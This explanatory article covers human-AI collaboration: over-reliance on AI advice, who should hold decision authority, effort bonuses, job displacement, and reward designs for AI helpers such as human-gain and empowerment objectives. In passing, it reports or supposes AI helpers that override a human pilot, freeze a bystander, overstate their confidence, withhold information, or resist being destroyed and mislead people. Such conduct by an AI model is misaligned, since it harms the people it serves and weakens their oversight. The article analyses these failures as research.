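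Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that the AI with 85% accuracy would have done far better without the recruiters, who reduced its accuracy to about 74% by overriding it. Even recruiters with the nearly perfect AI rejected about one in seven of its recommendations. For this task, following the advice more often would have helped more than staying alert. Collins also notes that the instructions described the two imperfect tools differently, for example as having performed "well" or "very well", which might have affected how hard people worked.

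In principle, more accurate advice can make a person and an AI less accurate together, as Dell'Acqua shows with a simple model. Suppose a person who checks a case always gets it right, but thinks checking is worth the effort only if it raises accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. They will then check only cases where the AI is less than 90% likely to be right. If the AI has a 60% chance of being right on each case, they check every case and get them all right. If that chance rises to 92%, they stop checking and get only 92% right. Accuracy returns to 100% only when the AI is perfect. Real checks are less reliable, as the recruiters' 72% shows, and the less reliable they are, the less accuracy the pair loses when people stop checking.

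The recruiters fit the pattern in both of Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analyses, in which people working with AI did better than people alone but not better than whichever of the two performed best alone. In the 2024 data, the combinations fell short mostly on tasks that required a decision. MIT Sloan's summary reports more promising results for creative tasks, where people and AI can contribute different things to one product.

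*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which revisits the 2024 data, argues that researchers have paid too little attention to whether people can learn to use an AI well, and calls for experiments that test learning directly. The Super Mario teams show why, since an experiment would have recorded a loss of 8% if it had stopped after one round, but no loss if it had measured only the last.

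### Who should make the decision

A firm can influence people's effort by choosing whether a worker or an AI has the final say. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) ask when each should have it.

Suppose a firm is choosing a supplier. The best supplier for the firm is worth B to it. The worker prefers another, perhaps because it is easier to deal with, and that one is worth αB to the firm, where α is at most 1. At first nobody knows which supplier is which, and a bad choice would be so costly that choosing blindly is worse than choosing none. The AI finds out with probability E, and the worker with probability e, which rises with the worker's effort.

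If the AI has the final say, the firm gets its preferred supplier whenever the AI finds it, and otherwise relies on the worker. The firm's expected result is

EB + (1 − E)eαB

If the worker has the final say, the worker's choice comes first and the AI's recommendation is the fallback:

eαB + (1 − e)EB

The worker decides how much effort to put into the search after seeing who is in charge. When the AI decides, the worker's information matters only if the AI finds nothing, so a better AI gives the worker less reason to look. When the worker decides, they have more reason to look, because they can choose their own favourite supplier. They still have some reason to leave the search to the AI, since they get a fraction β of their full benefit from the supplier it recommends.

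If the worker gets a benefit of 1 from their favourite supplier, and effort has a simple cost that Athey and colleagues use, e is 1 − E when the AI decides and 1 − βE when the worker decides. The table shows the results for B = 10, α = 0.9 and β = 0.5.

| Chance that the AI finds out | Worker's chance if the AI decides | Firm's result if the AI decides | Worker's chance if the worker decides | Firm's result if the worker decides |
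|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9.0 | 1 | 9.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 8.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 0.6 | 8.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 10.0 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

An AI that succeeds 40% or 80% of the time leaves the firm worse off than having no AI, whether the worker or the AI makes the final decision. The firm loses more from the worker's reduced effort than it gains from the AI's information. If the firm uses one of these AIs anyway, the worker should make the final decision, but a perfect AI should decide alone.

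These figures come directly from the two payoff formulas. Athey and colleagues also give a shortcut for comparing the two arrangements, but it seems to invert a ratio, and for this cost of effort it would always favour the AI.

In their model, a firm might deliberately use a less reliable AI to keep the worker searching, or even an "antagonistic AI", whose recommendations the worker dislikes and so tries harder to avoid. Both conclusions depend on the worker's effort falling steeply as the AI improves. If effort hardly changes, or the worker's preferences are very different from the firm's, a better AI is always worth having. Judging by the recruiters' results, a firm that downgraded from the 85% AI to keep them alert would have given up a tool that did better without them.

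In the model, the AI's own accuracy can also be the wrong training target. Bryan and Gans, in *Training AI for when humans will use it*, argue that maximising an AI's accuracy is generally not best when a person will combine its predictions with other information. A designer who rewarded the AI for its own correct recommendations would always prefer 40% to 0 in the table, but one who rewarded it for the firm's result would not always do so. The second designer would also have to check whether the AI had learned to withhold useful information because the worker tries harder without it.

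### Paying people to think for themselves

Instead of making the AI worse, an employer can make effort more worthwhile. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, begin with the choice between accepting an AI's answer and working out one's own. Let R be the reward for a correct answer, L the penalty for a wrong one and c what the effort costs the person. A person who wants the highest expected payoff accepts the AI's answer if

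P_AI ≥ P_H − c/(R + L)

where P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right. Suppose a correct answer earns 6p, a wrong one loses nothing and the effort costs the equivalent of 1p. A person who would be right 80% of the time should still accept an answer that is only 70% likely to be right, because the extra 10 points of accuracy earn them just 0.6p. The person can know all the probabilities and distrust nothing, and still rely on the AI too much.

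A bonus for correct independent answers can fix this. A bonus of c/P_H, or 1.25p in the example, compensates for the effort on average, so the person does best by relying on whichever source is more likely to be right.

Holstein and colleagues tested two bonuses with 180 people, 60 in each of three groups. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images with help from an AI that showed its confidence. The researchers chose ten images that people and the AI had classified equally well, ten that the AI had classified better, and ten that people had classified better.

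- The first group earned 6p for each correct answer, whether or not they accepted the AI's.
- The second earned 3p for a correct answer plus 3p if they had chosen to solve the image themselves.
- The third earned 3p plus a bonus of 6p for solving an image themselves, but only where the AI's confidence was low.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
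| Correct overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people outperform the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Correct where the AI outperforms people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The targeted bonus changed where people put their effort. They accepted the AI's answer on 45% of images without the bonus and 10% with it, and their accuracy rose most where human judgement could add the most.

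The bonus on every image, which was meant to reward independent thought, had a less useful effect. Many people chose to solve an image themselves, which earned them the bonus, and then gave the AI's answer anyway. This happened 45% of the time, compared with 17% in the group without a bonus. Some of these people may have honestly agreed with the AI, but several wrote that they had done it for the money.

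The large drop in reliance is convincing, but the gains in accuracy are less certain. Holstein and colleagues report them as statistically significant, but the main gain, on images where people outperform the AI, was about a quarter of a standard deviation. A difference that small between two groups of 60 would normally be within the range of chance. Their test results are far stronger than groups of this size would usually give, perhaps because of how they weighted people who completed more images.

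The targeted bonus also slowed people down and raised their mental load. Multiplying average accuracy by the number of images completed gives about 15.4 correct answers per person in five minutes, compared with 16.3 without a bonus. An employer might accept this lower output if careful decisions mattered more than clearing a long queue.

A scheme like this relies on the AI reporting its confidence accurately. If designers rewarded the AI for how often people accepted its answers, it could gain by overstating its confidence. That would remove the person's bonus in the cases that needed a human check. In this experiment, the AI's training did not depend on the bonuses, so any change in behaviour came from the people.

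### When replacing a worker pays the firm

Employers also decide whether to have a person on the task at all, and they consider costs that the team's result doesn't include. Suppose each point in the numerical example is worth $100 a day, the person costs $500 a day and the helper costs $100. Together they produce $1,000 a day, which leaves the firm $400 after costs. The helper alone produces only $800, but the firm keeps $700. The firm will therefore replace the person, even if the designers trained the helper with a joint-outcome reward and it learned to assist perfectly.

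In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo treat production as a set of tasks that either people or machines can do. When a machine takes over a task, the firm no longer needs people for it, which reduces demand for labour (the displacement effect). But if automation makes a product much cheaper, customers buy more of it or have more to spend elsewhere, which creates work in the tasks that people still do (the productivity effect). New tasks in which people have an advantage can also increase demand for labour.

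Acemoglu and Restrepo call a technology "so-so" if it is just good enough for firms to adopt but hardly more productive than the workers it replaces. It displaces as many workers as a much more productive technology would, but brings little productivity gain to make up for it.

Suppose a worker produces $900 of output a day and is paid $500, leaving the firm $400. An AI could produce $910 for $480, leaving $430. The firm would earn an extra $30 a day by replacing the worker, but output would rise by only $10, about 1%, and the worker would lose the $500 wage.

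Whether the economy as a whole gains depends on what the worker does next. If the AI's $480 reflects the electricity, equipment and labour it uses, the economy gets $430 from the AI plus whatever the worker produces elsewhere. If the worker produces $500, the total is $930, which is $30 more than the original $900. If the worker can find only a job that produces $400, the total is $830, and society loses $70 a day, although the firm profits.

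By contrast, if a much better AI could produce $2,000 of output for $100, the economy would gain even if the worker never found another job, although the worker might not receive any of that gain. Cheaper output might also lead the firm to hire more people in sales or delivery.

### Early evidence on jobs and skills

Studies published in 2025 disagreed about how much generative AI had reduced employment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used US payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall, and the decline was mainly in jobs where people used AI to automate work rather than support it.

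Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations. The two results can both be true, because firms may stop recruiting beginners long before they cut the hours or pay of existing employees, and because the countries have different labour markets. The Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when few workers had AI agents that could complete long tasks, so they are a poor guide to the effects of current systems.

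Neither study provides much evidence about how AI developers reward their models. A fall in junior hiring would be an employer's choice, whether the software had learned to take over or just did what the firm asked. Hiring fewer juniors could still affect skills, since beginners learn by doing the simpler work that AI now does. In the problem-solving experiment described earlier, a loss appeared after one short session with AI help, but a firm that stops hiring beginners may not notice the shortage of experienced staff for years.

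### How one cause can lead to another

The Super Mario, recruiter and image experiments are evidence about how people respond to AI, not about how rewards affect a helper's behaviour. The AI player came with the game, the recruiters received fixed predictions, and the image classifier had learned from labelled pictures. None of the experiments compared helpers trained with different rewards, and in each one the AI behaved the same way whatever its partner did.

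Those responses can still affect what a helper learns later. Suppose a person has relied on assistance for so long that they would now achieve only 7 alone and 7.8 with the helper, while the helper alone still achieves 8. If the designers retrain the helper with this person, it will learn to take over even under a joint-outcome reward, because 8 is now the best available result. Before the person's skills declined, it would have learned to assist under the same reward, because assisting would have produced a result of 10.

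If a month of practice would restore the person's skills, the team would lose 2 points on every later task by leaving the helper in charge. A reward for each day's result doesn't capture this loss, because results are worse in the first days of practice. The employer might detect it by having the person do some tasks alone before each retraining and comparing the results with earlier ones. Once the employer has given the whole job to the helper, there is nobody left to test, and the records used for retraining will contain no examples of the pair working together.

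## Rewarding the helper for what the human achieves or can do

The rewards discussed so far depend on the team's result or on the helper's part in it. A designer can also reward the helper for what the human achieves, such as the points they score in a game, or for what the human could do next, whether or not they do it.

In the numerical example, suppose the helper's reward is the value of the tasks the person completes. The helper earns 9 for waiting, 10 for assisting and 0 for taking over, so it learns to assist. But it would also learn to assist if its own work were worth 12, and the team would then lose 2 points each time.

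Designers can limit this loss by rewarding the helper for both the team's result and the person's achievement. If the person's achievement has weight α, assisting earns 10 + 10α and taking over earns 12, so the helper assists when α is above 0.2. The weight determines how much of the team's result the designer will give up to keep the person involved.

### Human gain in Honor of Kings

Gao and colleagues tested a combination of this kind in Honor of Kings. They took Wukong, an existing agent trained to win, and trained it further alongside a model of a human player. This player model earned points for things players had said they wanted, including a high personal score, a part in team fights, spectacular moves and in-game resources.

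A good player earns many of these points without any special help, so Gao and colleagues subtract what the human would have earned beside the old agent. They first paired the old agent with the human model and trained a network, V₀, to predict the human's future points from the current state of the game. They then froze this network and trained the new agent. The human gain from action a in situation s is

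Δ(s, a) = E[G_H | s, a] − V₀(s)

where G_H is the total of the human's later points, with later points counting for slightly less. The agent's credit for the action is

A(s, a) + α[Δ(s, a) − Δ̄(s)]

where A is the usual credit for the team's result, and Δ̄ is the average gain from the actions that help the human. Gao and colleagues set α to 2.

Suppose the human would earn 9 points beside the old agent. One action raises this to 12 and another to 10, so their gains are 3 and 1. If the agent chooses these two equally often, the average helpful gain is 2. Before multiplying by α, the human part of the credit is +1 for the first action and −1 for the second. An action that lowers the human's points to 8 gets −3.

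The new agent cannot change V₀ by making the human play worse, because the network no longer learns. But V₀ still depends on the current state of the game, so its prediction falls if the agent lets the human get into a weak position. As with the disabled tool, the agent gains nothing from this if the earlier action is scored too, and here the credit for that action includes all the points the human loses later.

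### Why adding the human's points directly went wrong

Gao and colleagues also trained an agent on the human's points without measuring gain. In 10,000 simulated games, this agent raised the human model's scores but won far fewer matches. It followed the human for the whole game, which gave it a part in the human's fights and highlights. The agent trained on human gain also followed the human more than Wukong did, but its win rate fell only slightly.

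They attribute this to the first agent getting credit for points the human would have earned anyway. That can't be the whole explanation, because V₀ and Δ̄ are the same for every action in a given situation. As with COMA's baseline, subtracting them should not change the average direction of training. In theory, both agents were learning to maximise the same combination of winning and human points.

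The difference probably came from noise or from the training algorithm's limit on the size of each update. Either could matter a lot in a game this complex, but neither guarantees that measuring gain would prevent the same behaviour elsewhere. Gao and colleagues also made the comparison only in simulation, because the agent that followed the human won too rarely to test with people.

### Results with 30 players

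Gao and colleagues then recruited 15 players from the top 1% and 15 from the top 30%. Each played 20 matches with four AI teammates, without knowing which agent controlled those teammates.

| | Top 1%, Wukong | Top 1%, human-gain agent | Top 30%, Wukong | Top 30%, human-gain agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| Player's score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
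| Participation rate | 46% | 58% | 41% | 59% |
| Resources | 5.3 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

The weaker group had higher personal scores with the new agent than the stronger group had with Wukong. Wukong had competed with a player for a monster and taken it, but in the same situation the new agent left the monster to the player. Players also rated the new agent higher for the gaming experience and overall.

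The drop in wins is less certain than the rise in scores. If each player divided their matches equally between the two agents, the stronger group won 78 of 150 matches with Wukong and 70 of 150 with the new agent. The weaker group went from 51 wins to 45. These differences could be due to chance, although wins also fell slightly in the simulated games.

Higher personal scores are unsurprising, because the agent's training rewarded the components of those scores. The players' ratings are better evidence that they benefited. The ratings also fit *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), in which task performance seemed to predict only weakly which AI teammates people preferred.

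But a person's score can rise without their play improving. The human's points are a local reward, even though the helper learns from them. A helper could weaken an opponent and leave the final blow to the player, who would get the points without becoming better at fighting. Gao and colleagues did not test how people played after the helpful agent had gone.

They did test a way to give up fewer wins. The agent helped with the human's personal goals only when it predicted a good enough chance of winning, and otherwise concentrated on the match. In simulation, a higher threshold for that chance led to more wins but lower human scores, so a designer could choose the threshold to suit the player.

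More recent work on language models also rewards one agent for improving another's performance. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) trains a model to write reasoning for a second model, which then writes a program. The first model's reward depends partly on how much better the second does with the reasoning than without it. Removing this part of the reward lowered the average score on programming tests by 3.3 points. Removing only the check that the final program was correct lowered it by 2.2 points, because reasoning can improve a program that still doesn't work. Help could likewise improve a person's work without making the task succeed, so a reward for human gain also needs a measure of whether the task succeeded.

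### Empowerment and the two doors

Human gain requires a list of things the person wants. Empowerment does not, because it measures how strongly a person's actions influence which future states occur. Let A be the person's action and S the state that follows. The mutual information between them is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

where H(S) is the uncertainty about the future state and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Both are in bits, and n equally likely outcomes have log₂ n bits of uncertainty. In the original definition, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005, empowerment is the largest mutual information the person could achieve by varying their actions.

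Suppose a person in a hall can stay there, try the left door or try the right door. A helper controls the locks.

| What the helper does | Where the person can choose to be | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves both doors locked | The hall | 0 bits |
| Unlocks the left door | The hall or the left room | 1 bit |
| Unlocks both doors | The hall or either room | 1.58 bits |
| Carries the person into the left room | Nowhere else | 0 bits |

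The helper scores highest by unlocking both doors, and it doesn't need to know where the person is going. Carrying them into the left room scores no better than leaving the doors locked, even if they wanted to go there. If both doors led to the same room, unlocking the second would not raise the score.

Variety in outcomes adds to a person's empowerment only if their actions affect which outcome occurs. If a coin toss decided which of two rooms the person ended up in, whatever they did, there would be 1 bit of uncertainty about the result. Knowing their action would not reduce that uncertainty, so their empowerment would be 0.

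### Clearing a path and landing a spacecraft

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained helpers to increase human empowerment, using the reward

R = R_original + c × human empowerment

where R_original covers the ordinary task and c sets the weight on empowerment. In their first test, a simulated human walked towards a goal in a small grid, and the helper could move blocks that were too heavy for the human. When four blocks surrounded the human, the empowerment helper cleared the way in all 100 trials.

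They compared it with a helper that worked out the human's goal from their movements. With only two possible goals, this helper also succeeded every time and was faster, averaging 2.6 steps compared with 4.8. But when any square could be the goal, its success rate fell to 50%. It sometimes put a block on the real goal, and the human then waited beside the block, which gave the helper no further clues.

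Du and colleagues also tested their method in Lunar Lander with 20 people. Each played 50 rounds with a helper trained with an empowerment bonus and 50 with a helper trained without one. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without. The bonus led the helper to steady the craft, which made it easier to steer towards the landing site. Players also found parts of the task easier, but the difference in how much control they felt was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions.

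A small weight on empowerment (0.001) helped, but when the weight was too high, the helper overrode the pilot and kept the craft hovering. A craft can reach more places while hovering than after landing, so an objective based mainly on future options can prevent the person from finishing the task.

### Learning how much the human's action mattered

To measure empowerment exactly, a program has to consider many possible sequences of actions, about 60 million for six actions over ten steps. In Lunar Lander, Du and colleagues instead simulated ten random continuations from each state and measured how much the craft's final positions varied. This is quick, but it can count random movement as control.

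Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced these simulations with learned estimates. They also used effective empowerment, which measures the influence of what the person actually tends to do, instead of the most influence they could have. The helper's reward at each step is an estimate of

log₂[P(future state | current state, human's action) / P(future state | current state)]

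Suppose a person ends up in the left room 50% of the time overall, and 90% of the time after choosing the left door. When they choose that door and reach the room, the helper earns log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits. If the person would have reached the room 50% of the time whatever they chose, the helper earns 0.

The networks learn these ratios by comparing real pairs of present and future states with mismatched pairs. Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment and the rewards people care about:

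√E ≤ (β/e)J

Here E is the person's effective empowerment, J is their average reward over all the goals they might have, and β measures how reliably they choose better actions. Increasing E therefore raises the lower bound on J. But the proof assumes that the possible goals are spread evenly over all states, that the person can eventually reach every state, and that the helper looks far enough ahead. It gives no guarantee for one person with one particular goal.

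In Overcooked, the helper worked with a model that imitated a human player. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91.3 with the learned method, compared with 69.3 when the helper acted at random and 5.1 with Du and colleagues' method. The learned method also scored highest in the other two kitchens. Myers and colleagues did not test it with real people.

In one kitchen, the helper waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one of its own. Filling another pot that was nearly full might have produced a soup sooner. The empowerment reward taught the helper to follow the human's choice, which avoids preempting the human but can take longer.

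### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. Such assistants often start with useful code but continue past the point where the programmer would have done something different. The programmer accepts the whole suggestion and then has to fix the end of it.

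Their method, Empower, teaches an assistant to write the predictable part and stop. It takes a finished program, cuts it at a random point and uses a language model to judge how predictable the next part is. The model assigns a probability to each token, which is a word or part of a word. Empower chooses the longest continuation for which

−log₂ P(continuation | program so far) < η

where η is a threshold set by the designer. This means that the continuation's probability must stay above 2^(−η). Suppose the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2.

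| Tokens included | Probability of the whole continuation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.05 |

If η is 0.32, the probability must stay above 0.80, so Empower keeps two tokens. If η is 4, the limit falls to 0.0625 and Empower keeps four. Ellis and colleagues used 0.32 in their main simulations and 4 in their study with people. They then trained the assistant to produce the chosen text and stop there, so it did not need to apply the rule while somebody was typing.

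The assistant never receives an empowerment reward. The link to empowerment is that a programmer's next token cannot carry more information about the future program than there is uncertainty about that token. If anyone could predict the token, typing it gives the programmer little influence over the program, so the assistant may as well type it.

Text that is hard to predict can still be unimportant. For example, the assistant might stop because it can't predict whether a programmer would call a variable "total" or "sum", even though the choice doesn't change what the program does. Predictable code can also be good practice for a beginner, and this method would train the assistant to write it for them.

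### What programmers preferred

Ellis and colleagues tested the assistant in a double-blind study with 18 people. Each participant worked on one of two Python problems for 25 minutes alone, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant was trained with Empower, and the other was the same language model without this training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
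|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per person | About 208 | About 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Empower's acceptance rate was 31% higher than the other assistant's, but the difference was only 1.9 percentage points. Participants rejected more than nine in ten suggestions from either assistant. Because Empower made fewer suggestions, each person accepted about 17 of them, compared with 21 from the other assistant.

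The 78% is 14 of 18 people, which is good evidence of a preference in this group. It is weaker evidence that empowerment was the reason, because people may have liked any assistant that made shorter, less frequent suggestions. In simulations, Empower did better than assistants trained to write a fixed or random number of tokens, but a language model played the programmer. The study with people did not include those assistants.

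Ellis and colleagues measured what people liked, accepted and deleted, which doesn't show whether participants wrote better programs or could program better afterwards. The assistant only completed text, while many current coding agents carry out whole tasks. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that research on such agents still prioritises autonomous task completion, and calls for measurable human-centred objectives. Ellis and colleagues suggest that an agent could act by itself when the person's next step is predictable and otherwise let the person decide, but they did not test this.

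### More options are not always better

People often give up options to get something they value. Myers and colleagues note that a family with a child has fewer holidays to choose from, but a helper should not discourage people from having children. Similarly, a pilot who wants to land doesn't benefit from being able to hover indefinitely.

One reply is to give empowerment only a small weight and let the task reward determine when to finish. Another is to use the person's goal when the helper knows it. The grid experiment supports the second reply, because the helper that inferred goals was faster as long as its list of possible goals was short and correct. Empowerment is most useful when a wrong guess about the goal would do harm.

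Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose measuring how well people can attain a wide range of possible goals. With the setting they recommend, a person's power in bits is

log₂ Σ C_g²

where C_g is the probability that the person attains goal g, reduced if it takes a long time. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to goals that the person can attain reliably.

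This measure also accounts for human mistakes. Suppose a person choosing from a menu is about 7.4 times as likely to pick the option they want as any other single option. With two options, they get what they want 88% of the time, and their power is 0.63 bits. With six, they get it 60% of the time, and their power rises to 1.09 bits. With 20, they get it only 28% of the time, and their power falls to 0.65 bits. The helper should therefore offer about six options, whereas under the original empowerment measure, a longer menu would always be better.

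Heitzig and Potham also show that a helper with this objective would sometimes ask for confirmation. If people give the wrong order 10% of the time and waiting does little harm, it would ask once before acting. These are mathematical results for very simple situations, and nobody has yet tested the objective with people. Heitzig and Potham also expect some worrying behaviour. The helper might prevent people from destroying it, because they would lose its help for good, or mislead people about one another if that made cooperation easier.

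### When people want the task done for them

A helper that always left the work to the person would be a nuisance whenever the person wanted to delegate. Somebody who takes a taxi, for example, does not want to drive it.

A person can have high empowerment without doing the work themselves. A taxi passenger has a lot of influence over the destination, because the driver goes wherever they ask. A helper that reliably carries out instructions can therefore score well, while one that does the same work without asking may not. This result depends on the measure treating the person's instructions as actions. A measure that counted only movements of the steering wheel would give the passenger no influence.

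*Human Tool* (2026) gives some evidence that people can benefit from doing less. It describes a system in which an AI agent plans the work, tracks progress, and asks the person for what it can't easily infer, such as their preferences and creative judgement. People who worked this way produced better results with less effort and felt more immersed in the task.

People's immediate approval is still an incomplete guide. A person may reasonably delegate a task and still regret losing the ability to do it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, warns that training for short-term satisfaction could favour behaviour that undermines people's empowerment in the long run. Severe cases were rare in the study, but even a small percentage adds up to thousands of conversations a day.

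### Influence that depends on the helper

Empowerment objectives usually measure what people can do while the helper is there. In the filing example, where only the helper can search the new system, the person can still get any document by asking the helper, so their empowerment hasn't fallen even though their solo value has dropped from 9 to 5.

Heitzig and Potham suggest making the helper plan as if it might break down at any time. Suppose a person has 4 bits of power with the helper and 2 bits alone. Teaching would raise the person's power alone to 3 bits, but the time it takes would lower their power with the helper to 3.95 bits. If the helper weights each figure by its probability, teaching is worthwhile when the chance of a breakdown is above about 5%. A helper that didn't plan for a breakdown would have no reason to teach. The teaching systems described earlier instead aim directly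 at what people can do alone.

Another weakness of effective empowerment is that it depends on people's habits. If somebody always takes the left door, their choice never varies, so the mutual information is 0 even when both doors are open. The helper gets no reward for keeping the right door unlocked, although the person might need it one day.

### When helping one person disempowers another

A helper can also increase its own user's influence at somebody else's expense. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this in small grids with a user, a bystander and an AI assistant. The bystander's disempowerment is

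D = J_ref − J

where J is the bystander's total effective empowerment over a round with the trained assistant, and J_ref is the total with an assistant that acts at random. If D is above 0, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

The simulated user and bystander each walked towards a goal that moved whenever they reached it, and boxes could block their way. Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. In each layout, they trained one assistant to increase the user's empowerment and another to help with the user's inferred goal.

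| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered, empowerment objective | Bystander disempowered, goal objective |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The objective made the biggest difference when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps. The assistant with the goal objective repeatedly froze the bystander when it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. The assistant with the empowerment objective had less reason to freeze anyone, because its estimate of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

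The lower figure of 27% seems to come from a simplification in how the researchers estimated empowerment, so it isn't evidence that the assistant had learned to respect the bystander. A more realistic estimate could make freezing worthwhile.

The percentages also don't measure how much influence the bystanders lost. Any loss counts under the definition, so rates near 50% are only weak evidence that the assistant tended to do harm. The gap between 27% and 96% is far too large to be due to chance.

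Some bystanders lost influence because the assistant blocked them. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them sometimes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the round. This happened with the empowerment objective but not with the goal objective. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no need to go there. This can count as disempowerment because the comparison is with a random assistant, which might have moved the box by accident. It would not count if the comparison were with an assistant that did nothing.

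Adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's in the helper's objective reduces the problem. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 other layouts where the empowerment objective had disempowered the bystander. The combined objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals.

A simple sum also lets a large gain for one person offset another's loss. Heitzig and Potham give more weight to people with little power. With one of their possible settings, taking away one person's last bit of choice would outweigh any benefit to three others who started with the same amount. The designer has to make an ethical choice about how much protection a bystander should get.

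### How the objectives compare

The table assumes that training works as intended and that the helper can affect the person in each of these ways. The bonus for cooperating is the one Biswas and colleagues tried in Overcooked, which rewards useful handovers.

| Objective | Preempting | Blocking | Replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local reward for completed tasks | Rewards it | Rewards it if the helper then gets the task | Rewards it, even if the helper does the work worse |
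| Marginal contribution, with the human's behaviour held fixed | Rewards it, because the work the human stopped doing is missing from the baseline | Can reward it for the same reason | Rewards it |
| Marginal contribution, with a baseline measured after the helper has acted | Discourages it if the result falls | Can reward damage done before the measurement | Rewards making the human dependent |
| Marginal contribution, with a baseline recorded before the helper arrives | Discourages it if the result falls | Discourages it if the result falls | Ignores lost skill unless the result falls |
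| Joint-outcome reward | Discourages it if the result falls | Discourages it if the result falls | Ignores lost skill unless the result falls |
| Joint-outcome reward with a bonus for cooperating | Discourages doing everything alone, but can reward needless handovers | Discourages it if it prevents handovers | Discourages it, sometimes even when the helper should take over |
| Human gain combined with the team's result | Discourages taking things the human gets points for | Discourages it if the human loses points | Keeps the human involved, but ignores what they can do alone |
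| Human empowerment | Discourages taking decisions away, but allows predictable work | Discourages blocking the user, but not bystanders | Discourages ending the human's influence, but usually ignores dependence on the helper |
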